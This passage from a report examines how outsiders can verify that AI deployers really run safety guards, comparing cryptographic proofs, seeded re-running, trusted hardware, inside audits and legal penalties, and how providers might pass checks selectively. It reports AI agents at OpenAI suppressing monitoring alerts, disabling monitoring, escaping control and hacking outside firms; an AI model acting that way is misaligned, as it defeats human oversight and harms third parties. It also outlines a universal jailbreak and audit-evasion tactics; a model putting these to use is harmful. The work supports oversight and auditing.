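2. She picks a random x, say 5, where the line gives 36. The deployer sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10, and she checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 36.
3. She picks a random y, say 4, where the second line gives 74. She works out g(5, 4) herself and gets 74 too.

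A deployer that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the verifier's random choice would almost certainly expose the false one. With n variables, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, but the verifier needs only n rounds. In a real proof, g encodes the guard's equations, and the deployer uses the commitment to show that the final value comes from the committed weights. Sable also replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the deployer's own messages, so the two don't have to be online at the same time.

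### What proofs have cost

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. It also cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, whereas Sable proves a whole reply in one pass.

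Much of the work that followed used far smaller models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, produced proofs for GPT-2. Solberg reports that this takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *zkComposer* (2026) split such proofs into parts that run in parallel and cut the proving time for GPT-2 by a factor of up to 6.84. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) took 14 seconds on a laptop to prove a model with 250,000 parameters.

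In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, more than 5,000 times faster.

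The table compares FlashProve and Sable with zkLLM. The zkLLM figures come from a later measurement in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Time to verify |
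|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one pass | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 9 s for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.78 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 397.5 s for 16,384 tokens | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

Both new systems still take far more computing time than ordinary use. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own serving software, or about 90 times as long as a faster commercial-style setup.

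Sable is also unsuitable for a secret guard. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 of them could recover every weight. That doesn't matter for an openly released guard such as Llama Guard. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment covers only about 16 million requests and takes 39 minutes to prepare for Maverick. A service with 100 million messages a day would use up a commitment in under four hours.

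Some researchers save time by checking only random parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the deployer commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks one path through it in about 12 milliseconds. But the deployer must reveal the weights along that path. Song's system aims to keep the weights hidden and works with the ordinary floating-point model. It took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. At the system's default settings, a deployer could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which is about 6.6 times as much work.

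### Proving the guard alone

A deployer that only wants to show that its guard works as stated needs to prove the guard's computation, not the main model's. Sable's proving time for 4,096 tokens works out to about 0.7 seconds per billion parameters per thousand tokens. At that rate, an eight-billion-parameter guard that reads a message and reply totaling 1,000 tokens would need about 6 seconds of proving, or 0.4 cents at the GPU price Solberg uses.

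Suppose the main model uses 200 billion parameters per token and processes 10,000 tokens, including earlier messages and hidden reasoning. At the same rate, proving its computation would take about 24 minutes and cost 98 cents. The guard does 0.4% as much computation as the main model, so a proof that costs 50 times as much as running the guard adds about 20% to the cost of the conversation. Proving the main model's computation as well would multiply the cost of the conversation by about 50.

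These are rough extrapolations, and proving short texts probably takes more computation than they suggest. FlashProve's speed falls from 111 tokens a second to 17 when it proves one request instead of a batch of 24. The advantage also shrinks when the main model uses fewer parameters per token. Maverick uses only about twice as many as the guard in the example.

By default, each FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a guard whose first word is "safe" or "unsafe", though not for a chatbot's reply. However, FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so a guard couldn't process a long conversation in one pass.

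Storage would also be a problem. If a guard's proofs were as large as Maverick's, 100 million proofs a day would take up about 1.9 petabytes. A large deployer would more plausibly publish hashes of all its conversations and verdicts, then generate proofs only for those an auditor picks at random.

### Whether the guard saw the reply on the screen

A valid proof shows that the committed guard returns "safe" for the text t, but not that t is what the user read. A user who checks the proof herself can compare t with her own message and the reply, and so notice if the deployer ran the proof on some other text. An auditor can't make that comparison from the deployer's proofs alone. A deployer that skipped the guard on some replies could leave those replies out of what it submits, so the auditor needs conversations from another source, such as the auditor's own accounts or users who volunteer copies.

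The proof also doesn't show when the guard ran. Song says such proofs establish that the provider possesses a valid computation, not which GPU did what. A deployer could show replies unscreened and run the guard only when somebody asks for a proof. The user loses nothing if the guard would have passed the reply, but if it would have blocked the reply, the user has already read it by the time the deployer fails to prove a "safe" verdict. To prevent this, the user's app would have to hold back each reply until the proof arrived.

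The deployer could also tamper with what the guard reads, for example by putting a hidden sentence before the message that tells the guard to treat everything after it as harmless. Solberg deals with hidden prompts by having the client check the full token sequence and reject any proof that covers extra tokens. For this to work with a guard, the deployer would have to publish the template that wraps each message. The code that acts on the verdict is also outside the proof, so the deployer could prove that the guard returned "unsafe" and still show the reply.

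Proving the main model's computation doesn't fill these gaps. Song excludes external classifiers from the first version of FlashProve-Next, although a deployer could cover one by publishing a separate commitment to it.

Another difficulty is that Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of a whole-number version of a model, while services normally use floating-point arithmetic. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version of a guard that chooses between two verdicts should disagree with the original less often, since most texts aren't close to the threshold. Still, even an honest deployer would have to use the whole-number guard in its service, or some of its verdicts would fail the check.

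Trusting the mathematics also means trusting the software that implements it. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

### Running the guard again

Re-running requires the deployer to keep a log of inputs, outputs and random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices). A verifier with the same weights picks entries at random, repeats the computation and compares the results. Chance differences complicate the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model, set to always pick the most likely token, gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

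Their method, Token-DiFR, uses the seed to separate rounding noise from cheating. A model gives each possible next token a score ℓ. Many services then add random noise g, multiplied by the temperature T, and write the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T·g

Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce g exactly. Suppose T is 1, two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the service should write the second token. On another chip, rounding might change the scores to 2.01 and 1.79, but the second token still has the higher total. Rounding changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal.

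The verifier scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest total she calculates. The score is zero if the service wrote the token she expected, and 0.2 if it wrote the first token in the example. She averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest systems.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest systems. The test separated 4-bit copies from the original within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. They also report detecting 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, which the distribution tests without seeds mostly failed to do.

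The method worked less well when the researchers pooled honest results from different types of GPU. On the largest model, the standard score then couldn't reliably detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0, although other ways of combining the scores could.

A customer can do without seeds by setting the temperature to zero, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could then behave honestly at that setting and cheat at others. A guard that always gives its most likely verdict also needs no seed, and it avoids this problem because there is no other setting at which the provider could cheat.

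But verdicts carry much less information than long replies. Suppose a guard would block 1% of conversations, and the deployer skips it on a random tenth of them and writes "safe" in the log. Only one log entry in 1,000 is false, because the guard would have passed nearly all the skipped conversations. The chance of finding at least one false entry in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of false entries. In this example, the auditor must check about 3,000 entries for a 95% chance of finding one.

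She could do better with Activation-DiFR, another method from the same paper. The provider stores a short fingerprint of the numbers inside the model at chosen tokens, and the verifier recomputes it. In the experiments, two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy. If a guard's log contained such fingerprints, every skipped conversation would lack a valid one, and a sample of 29 conversations would have a 95% chance of including a skipped one. The deployer could still fill in the fingerprints later by running the guard on saved text, but it would then save no computation. Karvonen and colleagues tested chat models, so nobody yet knows how well the fingerprints work on guards.

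### Who sees the weights and the conversations

Song's main objection to re-running is that customers of a closed service lack the weights, the hidden context and the seed. An auditor could have them if the deployer deposited a copy of its guard with her and gave her its logs. A deployer unwilling to release the guard could let her run the check on its own machines, but she would then have to trust those machines. Putting both parties' data in a TEE would solve that, but would again require trusting the chip maker.

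Users' conversations are harder to protect. The auditor can't delete names and addresses from the log, because the guard's calculation depends on the exact text. She could use only conversations that users have agreed to share, or ones she wrote herself. Both are easier to obtain than permission from 3,000 strangers to read their chats, but neither is a random sample of the traffic.

A zero-knowledge proof could let the auditor check a random sample of conversations without reading them. The deployer would publish a hash of each conversation and prove that the committed guard returned "safe" for a text with that hash. Each user could check that their conversation matched its hash. The deployer would have to mix a secret random value into each hash and give it to that user, so that the auditor couldn't identify short messages by guessing them. Proving the hash would probably take little extra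 computation. Solberg has built a component, intended for shrinking Sable's proofs, that proves each 64-byte step of a hash in under 3 microseconds. But Sable can't hide the text, and Solberg warns against putting different customers' requests into one proof because that would leak their prompts to each other.

### Proofs and re-running compared with trusted hardware

A TEE on a current GPU typically slows a busy service by a few per cent, while a proof takes dozens of times as long as the computation it covers. Re-running requires little from the deployer beyond keeping the log. Karvonen and colleagues give a rate of a few dollars per million tokens for modern models, so re-checking 3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost the auditor around ten dollars.

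Proofs require the least trust in other people, provided the software is sound. Re-running requires the deployer to trust the auditor with its guard, and the public to trust her report. Schnabl and colleagues suggest reducing the deployer's dependence on a single chip maker by running the same audit on several companies' TEEs and letting each party choose which signature to believe. But the model and the audit questions are then in every TEE, so breaking one is enough to leak both.

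Companies already sell services that run in TEEs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) judged in June that proof systems for realistic language models were still early-stage infrastructure. FlashProve came out five months later and is much faster, but Anthropic itself calls it "intermediate progress" and demonstrated it on Meta's model rather than on its own classifiers. Re-running is closer to practical use than proofs are. Token-DiFR works with an unmodified version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. A deployer that uses an openly released guard could start logging the guard's verdicts now, and an auditor could download the same guard to check them.

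## The case for audits with inside access and legal penalties

Re-running a guard shows an auditor how a program classified a piece of text, but many safeguards act after that. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, describes how the company limits help with cyberattacks. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model examines those and blocks high-risk replies. If an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes manually. It can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict the account or ban it.

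An outsider could roughly test the blocking. To test the bans, she would have to misbehave until OpenAI closed her account, and she would learn only about that account. She couldn't tell from any reply whether anyone reads the queue of flagged accounts. A hardware signature or a mathematical proof wouldn't help much either, because neither covers what an employee does with an alert.

Monitoring can also stop without any user noticing. According to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Customers could not have discovered this by sending prompts.

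Supporters of inside audits conclude that someone independent has to see the settings and logs and talk to the staff. For example, an auditor could ask for the list of accounts that crossed the threshold last month, pick 50 at random, and check whether each one was reviewed and a decision made. If reviewers missed one account in ten, her sample would include at least one missed account 99.5% of the time. She would also need to check that the list is complete, which she could do by sending prohibited requests from her own accounts beforehand and seeing whether those accounts appear on it. An auditor with access to the settings could also have established whether Claude's safeguards were active on the developer interface during the voting-information test.

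### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. Their four levels of assurance differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can do | What she could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
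| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | query several versions of a system, switch safety classifiers on and off, interview key staff | any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | months | remove and examine every safeguard, read escalation logs and incident records, interview staff across departments | problems in systems she didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
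| 3, high | several years | examine any system or decision, monitor changes continuously | deception that compromises the monitoring itself | several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | continuous | use tamper-evident logs and attested hardware, make surprise inspections, compare the findings of separate teams | entirely new methods of evasion | several million dollars a year |

Even at the first level, an auditor can send the same request with the classifier on and then off to learn which refusals it caused, which AP-Test can't do. But she mostly takes the company's word that the public gets the version she tested. At the second level she checks this herself, partly with statistical signatures that show whether the audited model is the deployed one. Those signatures are related to the outside tests of models, so they may share some of their blind spots. The fourth level adds hardware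 attestation. An inside audit therefore uses the other two approaches, and Brundage and colleagues don't present it as a replacement for them.

They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected the second to become practical by mid-2026, and suggested early 2027 for the third and late 2027 for the fourth if serious investment began soon. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, and few assessed safeguards.

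The proposal covers the whole company because an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the others. A developer may run preview versions for partners, custom versions for large customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the auditor sees only the safest of these, a favourable report will be accurate but give little information about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake portfolio blindness. They also note that a company can change its routing rules for some users or at certain times of day. An inside auditor could read such a rule in the settings, while an outside tester would find it only by luck.

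A company could still hide things from an auditor with inside access. For the highest levels, the proposal includes random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### What OpenAI gave the UK testers

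The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has had some of the deepest access to working safeguards that any company has described. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an account of the arrangement, which began in May 2025 and covered safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The Institute received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
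- versions of the models with some protections removed
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the ability to have particular safeguards switched off during tests

OpenAI also disabled its system for banning accounts so that the testers could keep working after they had set off alarms. Switching off individual safeguards helped too. When several layers are running, testers can miss a broken one because another stops the attack. Turning layers off one at a time exposes each to the attack.

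The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described gaps in coverage, where product settings let malicious content get in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed its settings in response.

By the end of the tests, the Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing an attack that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that monitoring would probably flag a real attacker, who would eventually be banned. That is plausible, but it depends on bans, the safeguard that outsiders can check least easily. Bans were turned off during the tests, so the testers didn't see an attacker get banned.

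Much of this work was also meant to improve the safeguards, and used prototypes and settings that OpenAI made specially for the tests. An auditor who wants to verify a public claim has to know what ordinary users get. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own findings from those that apply independent methods such as attacks. Both can help verify a safeguard claim. But the Forum acknowledges that documents describe the intended design rather than the system in operation, so a reviewer who only reads them could approve a filter that is not switched on.

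### The GPT-5.5 configuration

Before GPT-5.5 launched in 2026, the Institute tested its safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI reports that the testers found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it gave the Institute had a configuration issue, and the testers could not verify that the final configuration worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarises the Institute's own account, matches OpenAI's report.

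OpenAI also reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from a separate series of outside cyber tests. This suggests that the repairs helped, though it is easier to block attacks the company has already seen than new ones. The Institute has not publicly confirmed this result.

OpenAI disclosed the problem itself, and nothing suggests that it was trying to hide a weak safeguard. But even though the Institute had far more access than a customer, one setup mistake kept it from confirming what users would get. If the issue was a wrong setting, the testers might have caught it at the start by comparing the hash of their version with that of the planned release, so this kind of check is still needed with inside access.

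Other testers of GPT-5.5 had a milder version of the same problem. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two early versions of the model with the biological content filters switched off. Those versions differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

### Which laws reach a claim about a live safeguard

OpenAI gave both government institutes access under voluntary agreements. Supporters of legal powers want access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, and penalties for companies that lie. As of December 2026, several laws offer some of this, but none was written specifically to verify that a safeguard is running.

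#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider for, among other things, refusing access for an evaluation or giving misleading information in answer to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

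These powers apply indirectly to safeguards in live use. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice lists filtering inputs and outputs as one way to do so. The Commission could therefore ask whether a filter is running and fine the provider for a false answer. False advertising is not in itself grounds for a fine under Article 101. The rules apply to model providers, so they often won't cover a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

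The first cases may not settle how far the powers extend to safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. These would concern AI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covers those incidents.

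#### The US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a more direct power, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers. In 2020 it brought a case against the video-calling company Zoom, which had advertised end-to-end encryption. Such encryption should prevent even the provider from viewing a meeting, but the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could give it access. An ordinary customer had little chance of discovering this. The settlement required regular independent assessments of Zoom's security. A deployer that advertised a safeguard it didn't run would be open to the same kind of case, provided the claim mattered to consumers.

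In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Axios, 2026) first reported the subpoenas, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also covered them. According to an Axios source quoted in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguarding practices and marketing materials. Investigators could use the material on safeguarding and marketing to compare what a company tells customers with what it does. The FTC is gathering evidence, and the subpoenas don't mean it has found a false claim.

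#### California and Florida

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not misstate how they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which would protect many honest mistakes. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, as can a large developer's failure to follow its framework.

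SB 53 therefore covers false claims about a deployed safeguard against biological weapons or major cyberattacks, but probably not false claims about a safeguard for voting information. Brundage and colleagues likewise judge that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act cover misuse only partially and leave out risks such as emotional dependence on AI.

California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but accuses the company of removing them during experiments. The suit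 therefore doesn't challenge a claim about safeguards in released models, although the ban on fraudulent business practices could support a suit that did. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The suit also illustrates what investigators can learn from inside a company. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Outside testers would have had no way to count the undisclosed incidents.

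Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, more directly concerns the product people use. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Proving such a broad assurance false is a different task from showing that a specific safeguard was off. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

#### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

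The size of the penalty matters if a deployer is skipping a guard to save money. At the GPU price Solberg uses, running an eight-billion-parameter guard on 100 million conversations a day would cost very roughly $3 million a year. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be smaller than that saving. California's unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total would depend on whether a court treated a misleading web page as one violation or counted every customer who relied on it. About 1,200 violations would equal a year's saving. Under the AI Act, a company with $10 billion in annual sales could owe up to $300 million, and a 1% chance of that fine would match the saving.

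Heavy penalties for false statements could also make companies vaguer. They might replace a filter's name and threshold, which investigators can check, with a statement like "We take safety seriously," which is hard to disprove. A law that punishes false statements would work better if it also required companies to publish specific details about their safeguards.

### Keeping an audit up to date

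Critics of inside audits point out that an audit describes the company only on the days the auditor was there. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviews of safety documents are point-in-time assessments and may miss later changes. This is a serious weakness for auditing a guard, because an engineer can change its threshold in a minute.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor filters and other settings continuously. Each certificate would list the model version, safety configuration and route to users that it covers, and a material change would automatically trigger a flag or downgrade.

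Anthropic's update to its biology classifier on 6 August 2026 shows how this might work. A certificate issued the day before would have needed review for Anthropic's own apps and platform, but would have stayed valid for Amazon Bedrock until the update arrived there. Schnabl and colleagues have already built attested audits that tie a test result to a particular model file.

It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this, and that AI companies may update their systems far more often than firms in other regulated industries. People will learn to ignore the warnings if every small edit suspends the certificate, but rules that are too relaxed could let someone raise a filter's threshold without triggering a review. Continuous monitoring also needs a trustworthy feed from the live system, and at the lower levels the auditor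 largely relies on the company to supply it.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues think that forbidding payment for favourable results is not enough, because the auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. They want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the company, and people to wait before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. They also recommend an official body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

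These rules are hard to satisfy in a small field. In other industries, auditors often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to their independence. Under the 10% rule, a firm that did one $1 million audit would need more than $10 million in total annual fees. There are few frontier developers to audit, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Many of the experts also hold shares in the companies. Under the proposal, they could contribute as specialists if they disclosed their holdings, but they could not lead an audit.

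Government testers don't need the company's fees, but they need its cooperation when access is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. The GPT-5.5 case is modest evidence that testers who depend on this cooperation can still publish unfavorable findings, since the Institute reported both the jailbreak and that it had not confirmed the repair. A commercial auditor with a contract to renew might have found it harder to publish these findings.

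### Secrecy, security and cost

An auditor who knows how a guard works could leak information that helps attackers defeat it. An auditor who works for two competitors could carry trade secrets between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use when they inspect each other before a merger, such as isolated rooms and small teams bound by confidentiality agreements. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices.

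Those precautions can conflict with the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want the tests run where the company can't see or influence them, so that it can't prepare. An auditor working on the company's monitored laptop doesn't have that protection. Trusted hardware might meet both needs, and the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. So far, those trials have covered only small systems not in public use.

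Users also have an interest in keeping their logged conversations private. An auditor who traces 50 flagged accounts through to a decision may have to read what those users wrote, and some of them will have done nothing wrong. She could start with the times, verdicts and reviewers' decisions, and read the conversations only when those records don't make sense.

A large developer can afford an audit more easily than a small one. Even the cheapest level starts at around $300,000, which could be the entire budget of a two-person company with a bot on Telegram. That company could more easily afford the extra $130 a month for a server with an enclave.

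## Whether a deployer can pass the checks and skip the safeguard for others

A deployer's claim usually covers every conversation, but each method of checking the claim examines only some of them. An outside tester sees the replies to her own probes, a signature or proof covers the reply it comes with, and an inside auditor reads a sample of the records. In each case, the person checking has to infer how the deployer handles the other conversations.

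Zhu and colleagues allow for this problem in their model of a dishonest provider. Applied to a guard, their formula is:

P(y | x) = (1 − q(x)) · P_on(y | x) + q(x) · P_off(y | x)

Here x is a message, y is a reply, P_on and P_off are the distributions of replies with the guard on and off, and q(x) is the probability that the deployer skips the guard on that message. If q is the same for every message, the auditor can estimate it from her probes. But q may depend on the message and on earlier requests. In selective compliance, q is zero for the auditor's probes and high for other messages, so she will find nothing wrong however many probes she sends.

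### Volkswagen and Meta

The best-known precedent comes from the car industry. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in about 590,000 diesel vehicles that detected when an emissions test was under way and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

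The government's routine checks had missed this, but researchers found it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software had no test to detect. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one car exceeded the US standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, and ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* puts the total cost to the company at more than $34 billion.

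Regulators then made their tests harder to anticipate. An EPA official refused to tell carmakers what the new tests were, saying "They don't need to know", according to Good Morning America's *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*. Europe has required on-road tests for all new passenger cars since 2019.

A more recent case is Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan, described in a Reuters investigation based on internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging it by keyword searches of its public ad library. Its staff identified the most popular search terms, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta denies that this was misleading, and points out that it removed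 the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Removing the ads benefited the users who would have seen them, but the search results were no longer a fair sample of what other users saw.

There seems to be no documented case of an AI deployer passing checks on a safeguard while skipping it for other users. A deployer would find this easier than Volkswagen found cheating on emissions tests, because Volkswagen's software was in cars that anyone could buy and drive, whereas a deployer's software stays on its own servers and can change overnight. Cai and colleagues list recognising tests and treating them differently as one of the practical ways to defeat model audits, and conclude that no software-only method available to users reliably catches a determined provider.

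### How many probes it takes

Suppose an honest deployer's guard blocks 98% of an auditor's probes, so 2% get through. A dishonest deployer uses the same guard but skips it on a random 5% of messages, and the main model answers every probe the guard doesn't check. The share of probes blocked falls to 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%, and the share that get through rises to 6.9%.

The auditor decides in advance how many misses will lead her to accuse the deployer. The binomial distribution gives the chance that she will do so:

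| Share of messages skipped | Expected misses | 50 probes, accuse at 4 misses | 200 probes, accuse at 9 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (false alarm) | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 6% | 15% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 46% | 94% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 86% | over 99.9% |

An auditor who sends 50 probes has less than an even chance of catching a deployer that skips the safeguard on 5% of messages. With 200 probes, she nearly always catches it, at about the same false-alarm rate. A deployer that skips the safeguard on only 1% of messages would still usually pass.

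These figures assume that the deployer is as likely to skip a probe as any other message. If it recognises and screens every probe, the auditor's chance of catching it is 2% in both columns, the same as her chance of accusing an honest deployer. Sending more probes would not help. If the deployer recognises four probes in five, it skips only 1% of the probes while still skipping 5% of ordinary messages, and the 200-probe test's chance of catching it falls from 94% to 15%.

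The deployer might also skip the guard for certain customers instead of certain messages. If it exempts 5% of accounts and the auditor sends all 200 probes from one account, she has only about a 7% chance of catching it, because her account is probably not exempt. Her chance rises to 65% if she sends ten probes from each of 20 accounts, and returns to 94% if she sends one from each of 200.

### Theory of audits that a provider can anticipate

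Most theoretical work on manipulated audits concerns fairness, such as whether a lender approves two groups of applicants at similar rates. The problem is similar to that of a deployer running a safeguard only when checked, because a platform can give an auditor fair answers and its customers different ones.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who checks whether a platform's answers are fair and whether they are plausible, given what she knows about the task. It proves that a platform that knows what she will find plausible can always pass both checks. This is because an audit makes sense only if some set of answers is both fair and plausible, and a platform that knows both standards can find such a set and submit it. The auditor therefore has to keep her reference data private, and by the same reasoning, a public list of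 probes is a poor test of a guard.

Choosing questions cleverly may not help an auditor. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied a platform that answers truthfully during the audit but may change its model afterwards, as long as it would still give the same answers to the audited questions. They prove that if the model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling, since the answers to the audited questions put no limit on the answers to the others. A deployer that can turn a guard on or off for each message has this kind of flexibility. The researchers argue that regulators need more than black-box access.

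A platform may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 questions, 200 for each of two groups. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so a platform can hide an excess gap of one point by changing two answers.

The auditor can plant canaries, questions whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she asked them earlier through the public service. Her chance of catching the platform is:

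1 − (1 − c · m/n)^k

Here m is the number of changed answers, n is the number of questions, k is the number of canaries, and c is the chance that the platform fails to recognise a canary. If two of 400 answers are changed and there are 50 canaries with c = 0.8, her chance is only 18%.

To improve on this, Godinot and Azogagh's team make the platform answer a much longer list of questions. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of the answers using a cryptographic method that hides her selection from the platform. A cheating platform therefore has to falsify answers across the whole list, which makes a canary more likely to expose it. On a dataset of criminal defendants, the number of changes needed to hide half the racial gap rose from 39 to 156, and the chance of detection with 50 canaries rose from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where one group made up only 8% of the list, that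 chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

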